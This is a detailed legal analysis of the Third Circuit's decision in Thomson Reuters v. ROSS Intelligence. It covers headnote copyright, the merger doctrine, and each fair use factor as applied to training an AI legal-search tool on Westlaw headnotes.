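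Even on the narrower description, the record favours Thomson Reuters. Each of the 2,243 headnotes has at least two wordings, the judge's and the editor's, because Bibas included only headnotes that differ from the opinion. Ross had the opinions and could have used the judge's wording for free. Lexis, Westlaw's main rival, writes its own headnotes for many of the same opinions, and Thomson Reuters says a Ross expert admitted that the number and content of headnotes can vary between the two services. *Silvertop v. Kangaroo* (2019), which the developers cite for the merger rule, doesn't help them much either. The Third Circuit decided there that a banana costume had not merged with the idea of one, since a designer could make a costume look like a banana in many other ways.

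This doesn't fully settle the merger question, because the doctrine covers ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways as well as those that can be expressed in only one. A headnote with two possible wordings could still fall under it. A court could have asked, for each headnote, how many accurate short versions were available, and some of the 2,243 might have failed that test. Bibas compared every headnote with its opinion and its memo question, but he did so to determine whether LegalEase had copied, not to count alternative wordings.

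Thomson Reuters has a separate answer to the worry about monopoly, which is that infringement requires actual copying, so a rival who reads only the opinion and happens to write the same sentence has not infringed. That is legally correct, but in practice access and a similar text can be enough to prove copying. Westlaw has millions of headnotes, and most American lawyers have used it. A competitor that hires lawyers to write short summaries of the same opinions will sometimes come close to an existing headnote by chance, and may then have to show where each sentence came from. Lexis would seem to run this risk more than anyone, but its owner, Relx, also has headnotes to protect, and it filed a brief for Thomson Reuters, according to the list of filings in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

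The merger argument also failed before the panel. The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for writers who want their work to reach a wide public, had filed a brief for Ross in 2025. Three days after the ruling, its director, Dave Hansen, published Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), with a subtitle saying that the court "gets merger wrong" and a caption expressing the hope that only three judges will end up getting the doctrine "spectacularly wrong". This criticism is too harsh for the headnotes in this judgment, whose wording already differed from the judges'. It would be fairer if a later court read the decision to cover headnotes that barely depart from the opinion, where the editor has made the fewest choices and the merger argument is strongest.

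### Why the Key Number System went undecided

The first question Bibas sent to the Third Circuit covered the originality of both the headnotes and the Key Number System. In 2023 he had left the system's originality to a jury too, because Ross alleged that a computer program made most of the organizing decisions by rote and that the main topics follow the courses taught in law schools. In 2025 he held that neither point mattered, because a compilation need not be novel and Thomson Reuters had chosen one of many logical ways to sort the law. Ross's expert on law libraries, Richard Leiter, had admitted that other arrangements were possible, and Lexis uses a different one.

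Ross had material to challenge copyright in the Key Number System. Its brief traces the system to an older digest that West bought in 1889, and credits two New York lawyers, Benjamin and Austin Abbott, with the idea of indexing cases by topic and principle. But Ross used this only as history. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Ross restated the first question for the appeals court as whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable, leaving out the index.

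An appeals court normally decides only the arguments that the parties make in their briefs and treats the rest as forfeited. Montgomery-Reeves therefore dealt with the index in a footnote.

Ross may have thought it had little to gain, because the judgment against it covered only headnotes and Bibas had not found that Ross copied the Key Number System. His ruling that the system is original stands in the Delaware case, but there is no appellate decision on the point to bind other courts. Whether and how Ross used the system remains a question for trial.

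## Whether training served a different purpose

Once the courts held that the headnotes were protected, Ross's remaining defence was fair use, whose first factor is the purpose and character of the use. In a summary filed before the June hearing, Ross referred to its "internal use" of headnotes "in memos that served as training data", according to the filings listed by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Thomson Reuters wrote that Ross had taken a competitor's editorial work "to build its own commercial product". The judges had to decide whether the purpose of the copying was to carry out one step in making Ross's software or to serve the business the software was for.

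### What makes a use transformative

The word "transformative" doesn't appear in section 107. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court adopted it from an article by Judge Pierre Leval. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to use Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released a parody anyway. A lower court presumed the parody unfair because the group was selling it. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and told judges to ask whether a new work merely replaces the original or adds something with a further purpose or a different character. The more transformative the use, the less its commercial nature counts against it. The Court also recognized that a parody has to borrow enough for listeners to recognize the original song.

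In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the idea to software. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from the Java platform for its Android phones. Declaring code is the set of labels programmers use to call up ready-made tasks. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks but kept the labels so that programmers who knew Java could write Android apps without learning new ones. The Court found the copying transformative because Google had used the labels to build a new platform for smartphones, even though it did so for profit and the labels did the same job as before.

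Two years later the Court took a narrower view in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died, the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court said this wasn't enough, because Goldsmith also licensed her photographs to magazines for stories about Prince. When the original and the new use have the same or highly similar purposes and the new use is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use, "absent some other justification for copying".

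*Warhol* made Ross's position harder. Ross admitted that its use was commercial, so it had to show a substantially different purpose or a good reason for copying. But the Supreme Court had examined only the licence to the magazine, and said that the same copying might be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Ross could use this reasoning to ask the judges to look closely at what it did with the headnotes before considering the product it sold.

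### Copies that customers never see

Ross's best precedents were two Ninth Circuit cases on intermediate copying, which means copying a work while making a product whose final output does not contain it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console. Sega's cartridges held code that only a machine could read. Accolade copied the code, translated it into a form its engineers could read, and worked out what a game needed to run on the console. It then wrote its own games. The court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to reach the unprotected ideas inside it.

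*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this reasoning to a product that competed more directly with the original. Connectix copied the software built into Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit called it "modestly transformative" and accepted that Sony might lose some console sales to it.

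Ross also copied material, learned from it, and sold a product without the original in it. In 2023 Bibas reasoned that *Sega* and *Sony* would make the copying transformative if Ross's software had only studied the language of the headnotes to learn how to find quotations from judges, but that those cases wouldn't help Ross if it had used the headnotes to reproduce the creative work of Westlaw's editors. He left a jury to decide which account was true.

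By 2025 Bibas no longer thought the answer depended on that dispute. He acknowledged that intermediate copying made the first factor "much trickier" than it looked, but gave two reasons why *Sega*, *Sony* and *Google* didn't apply. Those cases were about computer code, which almost always serves a functional purpose, and Ross had copied prose. The copying in those cases had also been necessary to reach something that copyright didn't protect, while Ross could read every judicial opinion without the headnotes. Following *Warhol*, he considered the "broad purpose and character" of Ross's use and found that it was not transformative, because Ross took the headnotes to make it easier to build a competing research tool.

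Bibas changed his mind after rereading the existing precedents and concluding that they depended on the copying being necessary. No new precedent prompted the change, since the Supreme Court had decided *Warhol* four months before his first opinion.

Bibas's first reason is weaker than his second, because courts have allowed intermediate copying of prose too. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit let the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin store students' papers to compare with later ones. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit approved the scanning of whole libraries to make books searchable. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Matthew Sag (2025) criticized Bibas for barely explaining how Ross's use differed from these. Sag wrote that Bibas came closest when he observed that Ross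 retrieved judicial opinions much as Westlaw does.

The need to copy fits those cases better. Turnitin can't check an essay against earlier essays it doesn't have, and nobody can index the words in a book without copying the book. Ross, by contrast, could have built its product from the opinions alone.

### The judges ask what was different

On appeal, Ross called its use "spectacularly transformative" (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling*, 2025). Thomson Reuters answered that a use cannot be transformative when it creates a commercial competitor to Westlaw (Bloomberg Law, *Reuters Urges Third Circuit to Back Win Over AI Fair Use Claim*, 2025). At the hearing on 11 June 2026, the judges repeatedly pressed Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, on how the product differed from Westlaw (Law360, *3rd Circ. Asks How Legal Tech AI Tool Differed From Westlaw*).

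Davies had trouble answering when Judge Emil Bove asked why Ross's product was transformative and not "just a different type of legal search engine", according to the Third Circuit's transcript, *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Davies pointed to the training memos, but Bove said he was asking about the finished product. Davies replied that Ross's software worked very differently internally, and that competition with Westlaw was good. Bove asked again what was "so different or transformative or earth-shattering" about it compared with logging into Westlaw in the morning, and added, "There's a lot of dancing going on right now."

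Davies then conceded that the two products were "at some level" the same for a lawyer looking for a case, but he named some differences, starting with Ross's plain-language questions and quoted answers. Ross had trained on only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, yet its product could answer questions on any legal subject because it had learned how legal language works.

Those are real merits in a search engine, but they don't help Ross much under the first factor, because they show that Ross may have found a better way to do what Westlaw does. Judge L. Felipe Restrepo asked how the product was transformational from the user's perspective. Davies said the judges should look instead at what Ross had done with the original work. Westlaw's customers read headnotes to understand an opinion, he said, while Ross used them to teach a model "how to think like a lawyer".

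Bove described two views of Ross's conduct to Dale Cendali, the lawyer for Thomson Reuters. One was that headnotes were a "cheat sheet" to opinions that everyone could read, and Ross had taken a shortcut by using them. The other, more favourable to Ross, was that it had used them to train a technology materially different from Westlaw's. Cendali said training was "just a means to an end". She argued that both companies had used headnotes to build legal-research platforms, and that this common purpose was decisive under *Warhol*.

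Cendali had a harder time with *Google v. Oracle*. Bove suggested that a headnote resembles declaring code, because a lawyer clicks on it to reach a passage in the public domain, much as a programmer uses a label to call a task. Cendali replied that *Google* was about compatibility, since the copying there let programmers use their existing skills on a new platform. She said that headnotes were prose written by people who had analysed the law, and that Ross had no compatibility problem to solve.

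Bove was less receptive to *Sega* and *Sony*. He reminded Davies that humans could not read the code in *Sega*, whereas Ross's employees could read judicial opinions. Davies replied that the opinions were not the copyrighted work, and that fair use did not strictly require necessity, only a legitimate purpose. When Davies explained that start-ups have to move fast and raise money, Bove said, "That sounds very commercial and you're talking about public policy." Bove also said he didn't think Ross's training was similar to what the companies in the Ninth Circuit cases had done.

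### The panel's reasoning

Montgomery-Reeves stated near the start of her opinion that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the panel reached this conclusion.

Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers to help them find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform that would also help lawyers do that. The panel accepted that Ross's use of headnotes in training, where its users didn't see them, "arguably" made a slight difference. But it gave more weight to the ultimate purpose, which was the same, and called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

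Bibas had said that the use was not transformative, while the panel allowed that training software on a headnote might serve a slightly different purpose from reading one. This didn't help Ross, because under *Warhol* a commercial use with only a slightly different purpose still needs a further justification for copying.

The panel then distinguished the precedents Ross had offered to justify its copying. According to Brinsa, it reasoned that people use Google's book search to find books, which is a different purpose from reading them, and that the search might even lead them to buy a copy. Ross, by contrast, wanted to replace Westlaw and didn't send users there. In the software cases, copying was necessary to reach functional elements and make programs work together. Ross had ten million free opinions from which to write its training questions, but it used headnotes because that was faster.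 "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the panel wrote.

Ross's conduct played a smaller part. At the hearing, Bove asked about evidence of bad faith, including Ross's communications with the law firm Dentons. Davies answered that under *Campbell*, being refused a licence doesn't weigh against fair use, and he quoted Leval's line that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". He also said Google had won against Oracle even though its executives knew they needed a licence. The Supreme Court had doubted in that case whether bad faith matters at all, and Bibas had concluded that it would make no difference in Ross's case.

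Brinsa reports that the panel described in a footnote how Ross tried to use the Westlaw credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after being told that this would break Westlaw's terms. An employee also used a student account and concealed that his employer competed with Westlaw. The panel said these facts weighed against Ross, if good faith matters in fair use at all. But its finding about the purpose of Ross's copying didn't depend on them, so a more scrupulous company would have faced the same problem if it had copied the same headnotes for the same product.

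### The training or the product

Suppose a company photocopies a rival's street guide to train its staff to give directions, then sells directions by telephone. Callers never see the guide. A judge could describe the purpose of the copying as training staff or as helping people find streets, which is also the guide's purpose. Both descriptions are true, and the choice between them may change the result under the first fair use factor.

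In *Amicus Brief of Abraham Kang in Supp of ROSS*, filed with Kunal Patel, Kang (2025) argued for judging the defendant's original use of the text separately from whether its product competes with the owner's. The brief concerned embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of text. In support, it described a case in which someone licensed the embeddings to build a search tool, and argued that the identical technology "would suddenly become lawful". Kang also argued that text works as functional "code" for a machine-learning model, so turning it into embeddings is like the reverse engineering that courts have allowed.

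The statute supports Kang to some extent. It refers to the purpose of "the use", and the infringing use was copying headnotes into training memos. No one did legal research by reading those memos. His approach also stops a judge from counting competition twice, once under the first factor and again under the fourth, which deals with the market.

But his comparison with code is too broad. Any text can serve as data for a model, so every training copy would count as functional, and the first factor would favour every developer regardless of what it was building. Cendali made a similar point when she told the judges that "you can't just say AI". She cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling that found training a generative model transformative but agreed with Bibas about Ross's search tool.

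The law professors supporting Thomson Reuters focused on a copyright owner's rights. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists fifteen of these professors, including Sandra Aistars and Robert Brauneis. Cendali cited a copyright professors' brief for the point that section 106 of the Copyright Act gives owners separate rights over reproduction and distribution. An unlicensed copy can therefore infringe even if its maker never shows it to anyone. She added that the court in *Sega* itself read the Act to cover intermediate copying.

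The professors are right that hidden copies are still reproductions, but that only explains why Ross needed a defence. Accolade's copies were reproductions too, and the Ninth Circuit excused them. The professors' point rules out any claim that hidden copying is automatically lawful, but it doesn't settle how a court should describe the purpose of the copying.

Thomson Reuters's preferred answer, that purpose means the product's purpose, also has a problem, because almost any two competitors have the same purpose if it is described broadly enough. Connectix's program and Sony's console both let people play PlayStation games, yet Connectix won. The table compares Ross with the cases it relied on.

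| Case | Material copied | Product | Competed with the owner's product? | Reason for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega* | Code from game cartridges | Games for Sega's console | Yes, with Sega's own games | No other way to learn how to make compatible games |
| *Sony* | Code from the PlayStation | A program for playing its games on a computer | Yes, with the console | No other way to study how the console worked |
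| *Google v. Oracle* | Labels from Java | A smartphone platform | No, in the Court's view | Programmers already knew the labels |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* | Whole books | A search tool for books | Not as a substitute for reading them | A book has to be copied before its text can be searched |
| *Ross* | Headnotes | A search tool for opinions | Yes | Faster than writing questions from the opinions |

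The company that did the copying won every case in the table except Ross's. The reason for copying explains the difference better than competition alone, since Accolade and Connectix also competed with the companies they copied from. They had to copy protected code to reach ideas that anyone may use. Ross already had the opinions, and its lawyer agreed that it could have written its questions from them.

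*Google v. Oracle* fits this explanation poorly. Google could have invented its own labels for most of the tasks, and the parties had agreed that it needed only 170 of the copied lines to use the Java language. Davies was therefore right that the law doesn't demand strict necessity, and *Warhol* refers to copying that is "reasonably necessary" to achieve a new purpose. But the copying in *Google* was largely a convenience for outside programmers, who would otherwise have had to relearn skills they had spent years acquiring. Ross's shortcut saved Ross time, and no lawyer using its product would have noticed whether a memo question came from a headnote or directly from an opinion.

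Ross's narrower description of its purpose also has a problem. Thomson Reuters had trained its own search software on headnotes, and Cendali told the judges that it began doing so four years before Ross existed. If so, training a legal search tool was already an established use of headnotes. Davies replied that Westlaw's software only led from one headnote to another, while Ross's led from a question to an opinion. He also dismissed the older software as a 2011 algorithm that Westlaw had never updated. These differences concern how well the two tools worked and what they searched, but the general purpose of the training was much the same.

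The panel was right to reject Ross's defence on the first factor, though its point about necessity is more persuasive than its point about ultimate purpose. A court that relied only on the similarity of the two products would struggle to explain *Sony*, but if it looked only at the act of training, it would have no reason to ask why Ross used its competitor's summaries when it had the judicial opinions themselves.

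### The building-code case

Two months before the hearing, another Third Circuit decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes*, gave Ross some hope. ASTM, which writes technical standards, had sued UpCodes, which puts building codes online, over the copying of standards incorporated into the International Building Code, a model code that governments adopt as law. On 7 April 2026, the court agreed with a Pennsylvania trial judge that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026). It cited a 2023 D.C. Circuit ruling that also found fair use in a suit brought by ASTM.

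On 27 April the court ordered both sides in the Ross case to file briefs on *UpCodes*. Both filed on 11 May, and each said the decision supported its position, according to a LawNext article carried by Xira. Davies opened the June hearing by saying that *UpCodes* required the judges to reverse. Cendali relied on the decision for the rule that the party claiming fair use must prove it.

Ross had some reason for optimism. If UpCodes, a business, can show its users the standards it copied and still have a good fair use defence, Ross might seem to have a better one, because it kept the headnotes inside its training system and its users never saw them.

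UpCodes copied standards that governments had adopted as law, whereas Ross copied headnotes, which never become law, however accurate they are. ASTM writes its standards to set good technical practice, but UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law requires. It needs the exact text to do that, because a builder who relies on a paraphrase could have the building condemned. Ross could give its users the law by quoting judges, and its product did so.

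The two rulings are therefore compatible. For the software cases, the panel distinguished copying out of necessity from copying for ease, and the same distinction separates *UpCodes* from *Ross*. *UpCodes* helps companies that need to reproduce the text of the law, but Ross already had that text and copied a competitor's guide to it. *UpCodes* was also a ruling on which side would probably win, while Bibas had decided Ross's defence on facts he considered undisputed.

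## How much was taken and what it did to Westlaw's market

Ross copied fewer than one in a thousand of Westlaw's headnotes and lost, while the company in the *UpCodes* case copied entire technical standards and was still likely to win on fair use. Purpose explains much of the difference, but the other three fair use factors also counted. Bibas and the panel agreed that the nature of the headnotes favoured Ross and that the market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, but they disagreed about the amount taken.

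### How creative the headnotes are

Thomson Reuters had won on originality because the law requires so little creativity, but that did not help it on the second fair use factor, which protects creative works more strongly. In 2023, Bibas leaned toward Ross on this factor but did not decide it, because the parties disputed how creative the headnotes were. In 2025, he gave the factor to Ross. He wrote that headnotes take editorial creativity and judgment, but less than a novelist or artist needs to make something from scratch. He thought the exact amount of creativity no longer mattered, since on any view the headnotes were "far from the most creative works".

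According to Brinsa, the panel agreed that the factor favored Ross, but only slightly, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Publication matters because authors normally get to decide when their work first appears. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that printed parts of Gerald Ford's memoirs before his publisher could. Westlaw's subscribers could already read the headnotes, so Ross's copying did not preempt their release.

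Ross wanted the second fair use factor to count for more. Bibas had observed that it "has rarely played a significant role" in such disputes. In its opening brief, Ross accused him of declaring the factor irrelevant, when *Campbell* requires judges to weigh all four together. But Bibas did count the factor in Ross's favour and only gave it less weight. Ross also cited the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling on technical standards, in which the second factor strongly supported fair use because the standards had become law. That ruling gives Ross little support, because headnotes describe the law but are not part of it.

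### Four ways to count the copying

Under the third factor, a court considers how much the defendant used "in relation to the copyrighted work as a whole". Westlaw has more than 28 million headnotes, and Ross put its use at 25,000, or 0.08%. 25,000 out of 28 million is closer to 0.09%, but the lower figure fits the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing. Google won *Google v. Oracle* after copying 0.4% of the Java code at issue.

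The judgment covers only 2,243 headnotes, so the share is even smaller. But a court can also treat each headnote as a separate work or count only what Ross showed its users.

| What the court counts | What it compares that with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 headnotes in the training memos | 28 million Westlaw headnotes | About 0.09% |
| 2,243 headnotes in the judgment | 28 million Westlaw headnotes | About 0.008% |
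| One copied headnote | The same headnote | All or most of it |
| Headnotes shown to Ross's users | Any of the above | None |

Bibas rejected the percentages. The magazine in *Harper & Row* had taken only about 300 words from Ford's memoirs, but the Supreme Court considered them the heart of the book. Bibas thought several thousand headnotes could likewise be the heart of Westlaw. He still decided the factor in Ross's favor, because none of the headnotes reached the public. He followed the Second Circuit's ruling on Google's book search. Google had scanned whole books but showed users only snippets, and the court focused on how much the public could read in place of the original.

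The panel found that the third fair use factor, the amount taken, favored Thomson Reuters. Brinsa reports that the panel asked whether Ross had taken more than necessary. It held that Ross had, because Ross could have used the judicial opinions instead and its purpose wasn't transformative. The panel added that each headnote is a complete work in itself, so the percentage taken didn't matter.

Ross's own argument on originality weakened its position on the amount taken. Ross had insisted that the only issue was whether headnotes are "individually copyrightable". If so, each headnote is also the "work as a whole", and Ross can't go back to measuring its copying against all 28 million headnotes. Both sides then changed their unit of measurement for the fourth factor. Ross, which wanted the court to compare its copying with all of Westlaw's headnotes, said the only relevant market was for headnotes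 by themselves. Thomson Reuters, which benefits from treating each headnote as a whole work, relied on the market for Westlaw.

The panel's approach to the amount copied has a drawback. If the defendant's purpose isn't transformative and a free alternative exists, it needed to copy nothing, so a company that took ten headnotes would do as badly as Ross, and the third factor mostly repeats the first. Still, *Campbell* told judges to ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose, which can help or hurt a defendant. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge in the *UpCodes* dispute found it reasonable to copy whole standards because the law had incorporated them in full.

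Bibas's approach keeps the third factor more separate from the first, but it favours anyone who keeps the copies out of sight. The statute's reference to the portion "used" supports the panel, since Ross used the headnotes whether or not its customers saw them.

Ross also argued that the headnotes were a small part of its training data compared with the graded passages. But the statute compares the copied portion with the owner's work, not the defendant's. Ross added that the wording of the headnotes was "fundamentally fungible" for training, meaning that other questions would have worked as well. That suggests Ross had no special interest in the editors' prose, but it also confirms that Ross didn't need it.

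### Three markets

Under the fourth factor, only harm from substitution counts as harm to the owner's market. The Supreme Court explained in *Campbell* that a parody that destroys demand for a song by ridiculing it causes no harm that copyright law recognizes. Courts also consider what the owner could earn from derivative markets, which *Campbell* limited to those that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop".

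Quoting *Harper & Row*, Bibas called the effect on the market "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag objected that the Supreme Court has since abandoned fixed rankings of the factors. He conceded, though, that the finding of market harm might be reasonable here, because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw. The appeals judges went straight to the subject at the June hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026).

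#### Legal research platforms

The evidence of harm is strongest in the market for Westlaw subscriptions. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "did not hide its intention" to compete there. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself directly with Westlaw, at prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the product would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. Ross had agreed in the trial court that the two companies were competitors.

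The opinion doesn't state how many firms switched or why. Some may have preferred asking questions in plain language. Stevens & Lee report that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of marketing a direct replacement at a lower price, while the panel described the prices as roughly equal. Ross would be a competitor in either case. The number of lost customers would matter more in calculating damages.

Ross argued that this was the wrong market because it had copied headnotes into the training memos, not Westlaw as a whole. It pointed out in its brief that the Supreme Court in *Google v. Oracle* had considered demand for the copied code in new smartphone technology, not the phone market in general. But that comparison doesn't favour Ross. The Court found that Java's owner had been poorly placed to succeed in smartphones, so Google's product took little business from it, whereas Thomson Reuters was already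 selling legal research to the customers Ross wanted.

#### Headnotes by themselves

If the market is for headnotes alone, Ross has a much easier case, because that market barely exists. Westlaw doesn't sell headnotes as a separate search tool, and Ross said there was no evidence that customers wanted one. Ross never sold headnotes or memos.

Ross also argued that Thomson Reuters could not now contradict its earlier statement that "no consumer has ever sought to purchase a separate" legal search tool. Thomson Reuters had written this while fighting Ross's antitrust counterclaims, which Bibas rejected.

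Thomson Reuters didn't need to sell its headnotes separately. It argued that they earn money as part of a subscription, and that a work can have commercial value without a price of its own. Newspapers don't usually sell their crosswords separately, but some people buy the paper for the crossword. Ross's narrow market, limited to headnotes, would leave out most of what makes a headnote valuable, because lawyers pay for the headnotes together with the opinions and the index.

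#### Data for training legal AI

The third possible market is for the headnotes as training data. In 2023, Bibas was unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever use its headnotes to train AI or sell them to someone who would, and left the question to a jury. In 2025, he thought it "obvious" that such a market could exist and held that a potential market was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data itself.

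Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Thomson Reuters trained WestSearch Plus and other Westlaw products on its headnotes. In 2025, Bibas had noted that the parties disputed whether the company used headnotes to improve its internal search.

Thomson Reuters used its own material for WestSearch Plus, so the tool shows that headnotes are useful for training legal search but not that anyone would have bought them for that purpose. According to Ross, Thomson Reuters had never licensed its headnotes for any purpose and had a policy against selling content to competitors, including for AI training. Ross's lawyer said at the hearing that Ross was the only company that had used headnotes for AI, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

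Thomson Reuters offered Ross's purchase of the memos as evidence of a market. The purchase proves that a start-up would spend $1 million on legal training data. It is weaker evidence of the price of a headnote, because Ross was also paying lawyers to find and grade passages, and LegalEase had no rights in the headnotes to sell.

Bibas had called this market potential, and Stevens & Lee report that Thomson Reuters called it "emerging". The AI Coalition for Data Integrity called it "established" in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, filed jointly with the Writers Guild of America West and others. The coalition also raised the issue of market dilution by generated text, although Ross's engine generated none. Companies may now pay regularly for training data, but Ross had closed by early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. A court relying on this market would have to decide whether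 to consider it as it existed when Ross copied the headnotes or as it developed later.

### Who had to prove what

Bibas relied on the markets for research platforms and for training data, but the panel seems to have needed only the first. Brinsa writes that the panel found the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. He mentions no finding about training data in his account of that factor.

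The evidence about training data was thin, so Bibas relied on the defendant's burden of proof. He held that Ross had not offered enough facts to show that the two markets "do not exist and would not be affected". That standard is hard to meet for a market that may appear only in the future, because showing that nobody has bought a licence hardly proves that nobody ever would.

Ross argued that the copyright owner must prove market harm, citing cases in which publishers lost on this factor after offering no evidence of it. At the hearing, Thomson Reuters relied heavily on the rule that the defendant has the burden of proof. Sterne Kessler reports that the judges questioned whether the analysis should depend on the burden at all. They also compared the case with *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista* (2003), in which the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a company that made its own previews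 of Disney films.

The burden of proof made little difference in the platform market. Ross had admitted that it competed with Westlaw, and the court had Ross's advertisements and evidence of customers who left. A judge could have required Thomson Reuters to prove a likely effect on that market and still ruled in its favour. The burden mattered more in the market for training data, where Thomson Reuters had refused to sell and nobody else had tried to buy.

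### When a lost licence fee counts as harm

Basing market harm on lost licence fees can also lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a reviewer quotes four lines of a poem, and the poet complains that she would have charged $50 for permission. She has lost $50 only if the reviewer needed permission, and he needed it only if the quotation was not fair use. If the court counts the $50 as a reason for finding the use unfair, it has assumed what it is supposed to decide.

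If every unpaid licence fee counted as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would always favour the copyright owner, because any defendant could have offered to pay. Ross could have paid for a licence if Thomson Reuters had been willing to sell one, but that alone can't show that Ross needed one.

Courts usually respond by counting only fees from markets that already exist or are likely to develop. The Second Circuit took this approach in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), after scientists at the oil company photocopied journal articles. The court counted the fees because publishers already sold permission for this kind of copying through a clearing house, independently of the lawsuit. *Campbell* imposes a similar limit by referring to markets that creators "would in general develop", which excludes licences for unfavourable reviews because poets, for example, don't generally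 sell them.

Thomson Reuters's supporters told the Third Circuit that Bibas's reasoning was not circular and that the company's refusal to license Ross made no difference. They have a point about the refusal, because an owner may keep a use for itself. A film studio, for example, doesn't lose its rights in a sequel by turning down a producer. *Campbell* also refers to creators in general, so one company's policy need not settle whether a market is likely.

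But this reply works better for an owner that might license someone else. According to Ross, Thomson Reuters refused to sell headnotes to any competitor, and a company training a legal search engine is very likely to be one. Ross cited a 2014 decision, *Cambridge University Press v. Patton*, in which the Eleventh Circuit considered a university's use of book excerpts in its courses. The court reasoned that unlicensed copying did little damage to a publisher's market if the publisher hadn't thought a licence worth offering. That case involved non-profit teaching, so it helps a commercial rival only to a limited extent, but it does show that a court may consider an owner's licensing habits.

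If Thomson Reuters would never have granted the licence, it lost little in licence fees. It stood to lose the advantage of being the only company that could train a search tool on its headnotes. That is a real commercial interest, but its value comes from Westlaw's competition with other research platforms. The separate market for training data therefore adds little to the argument, and the panel had a stronger basis for relying on direct competition.

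### A rival built on public opinions

Ross's direct competition with Westlaw is also difficult to treat as harm under copyright law. Ross argued that any customers Westlaw lost went to a search engine that quoted public opinions and contained no headnotes. The Ninth Circuit had recognized in *Sony v. Connectix* that copyright doesn't protect a company from competition as such. In the case about Google's book search, the Second Circuit had asked whether the snippets could replace the copyright-protected parts of the books. Ross didn't give lawyers who left Westlaw another way to read its headnotes.

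If Ross had paid lawyers to write all its questions from the opinions, and this had delayed its product by six months, it could still have offered much the same search engine, run the same advertisements and won over many of the same firms. On this view, copying the headnotes harmed Thomson Reuters only to the extent that it brought Ross to market sooner or more cheaply. The fact that some firms switched doesn't show how large that effect was.

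This was Ross's best argument on the fourth factor, and neither court fully answered it. Bibas found it enough that Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute". According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, Thomson Reuters similarly argued that AI training might be fair in some circumstances, but not where the purpose was "creating a commercial substitute for the original". Ross's intention to compete doesn't show which customers it gained by copying and which it would have gained anyway.

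A better answer comes from *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Ross's six-month head start might be small, but every new research company could get the same advantage if it could train its software on Westlaw's headnotes for free. Each would save the cost of writing its own questions and matching them to passages, while Thomson Reuters would still be paying its editors and, over time, would have less reason to do so. The copying would cause this harm even if no rival ever showed a headnote to its users.

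The first factor also affects the market analysis. Sterne Kessler reports that Ross argued at the hearing for a narrower market inquiry because its AI was "so transformational". The panel found Ross's use minimally transformative and unnecessary, which left Ross with little to excuse its effect on a direct competitor.

### The public benefit

Since *Google v. Oracle*, courts have also weighed what the public may gain from the copying against what the copyright owner may lose. In 2023 Bibas wanted a jury to decide what he called the "hotly debated question" of whether the public is better off if companies can train AI on copyrighted material.

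Ross claimed three benefits. It said its engine widened access to the law, citing a partnership with Northwestern's law school on access to justice. It also said that a loss would hold back AI development in the United States and hurt national security, and that the legal-research market badly needed competition. Three years into the lawsuit, Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, another AI research company, for $650 million. According to Ross, it then stopped offering Casetext independently, added its features to Westlaw and raised prices.

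Bibas answered in 2025 that judicial opinions are already freely available and "the public has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law". He reasoned that copyright serves the public by rewarding people who build good research tools. He thought *Google v. Oracle* was different because Ross could itself have created everything it took from Thomson Reuters, or hired LegalEase to do it. He also rejected a separate defence that Thomson Reuters had misused its copyrights to stifle competition, because Ross's antitrust claims had already failed.

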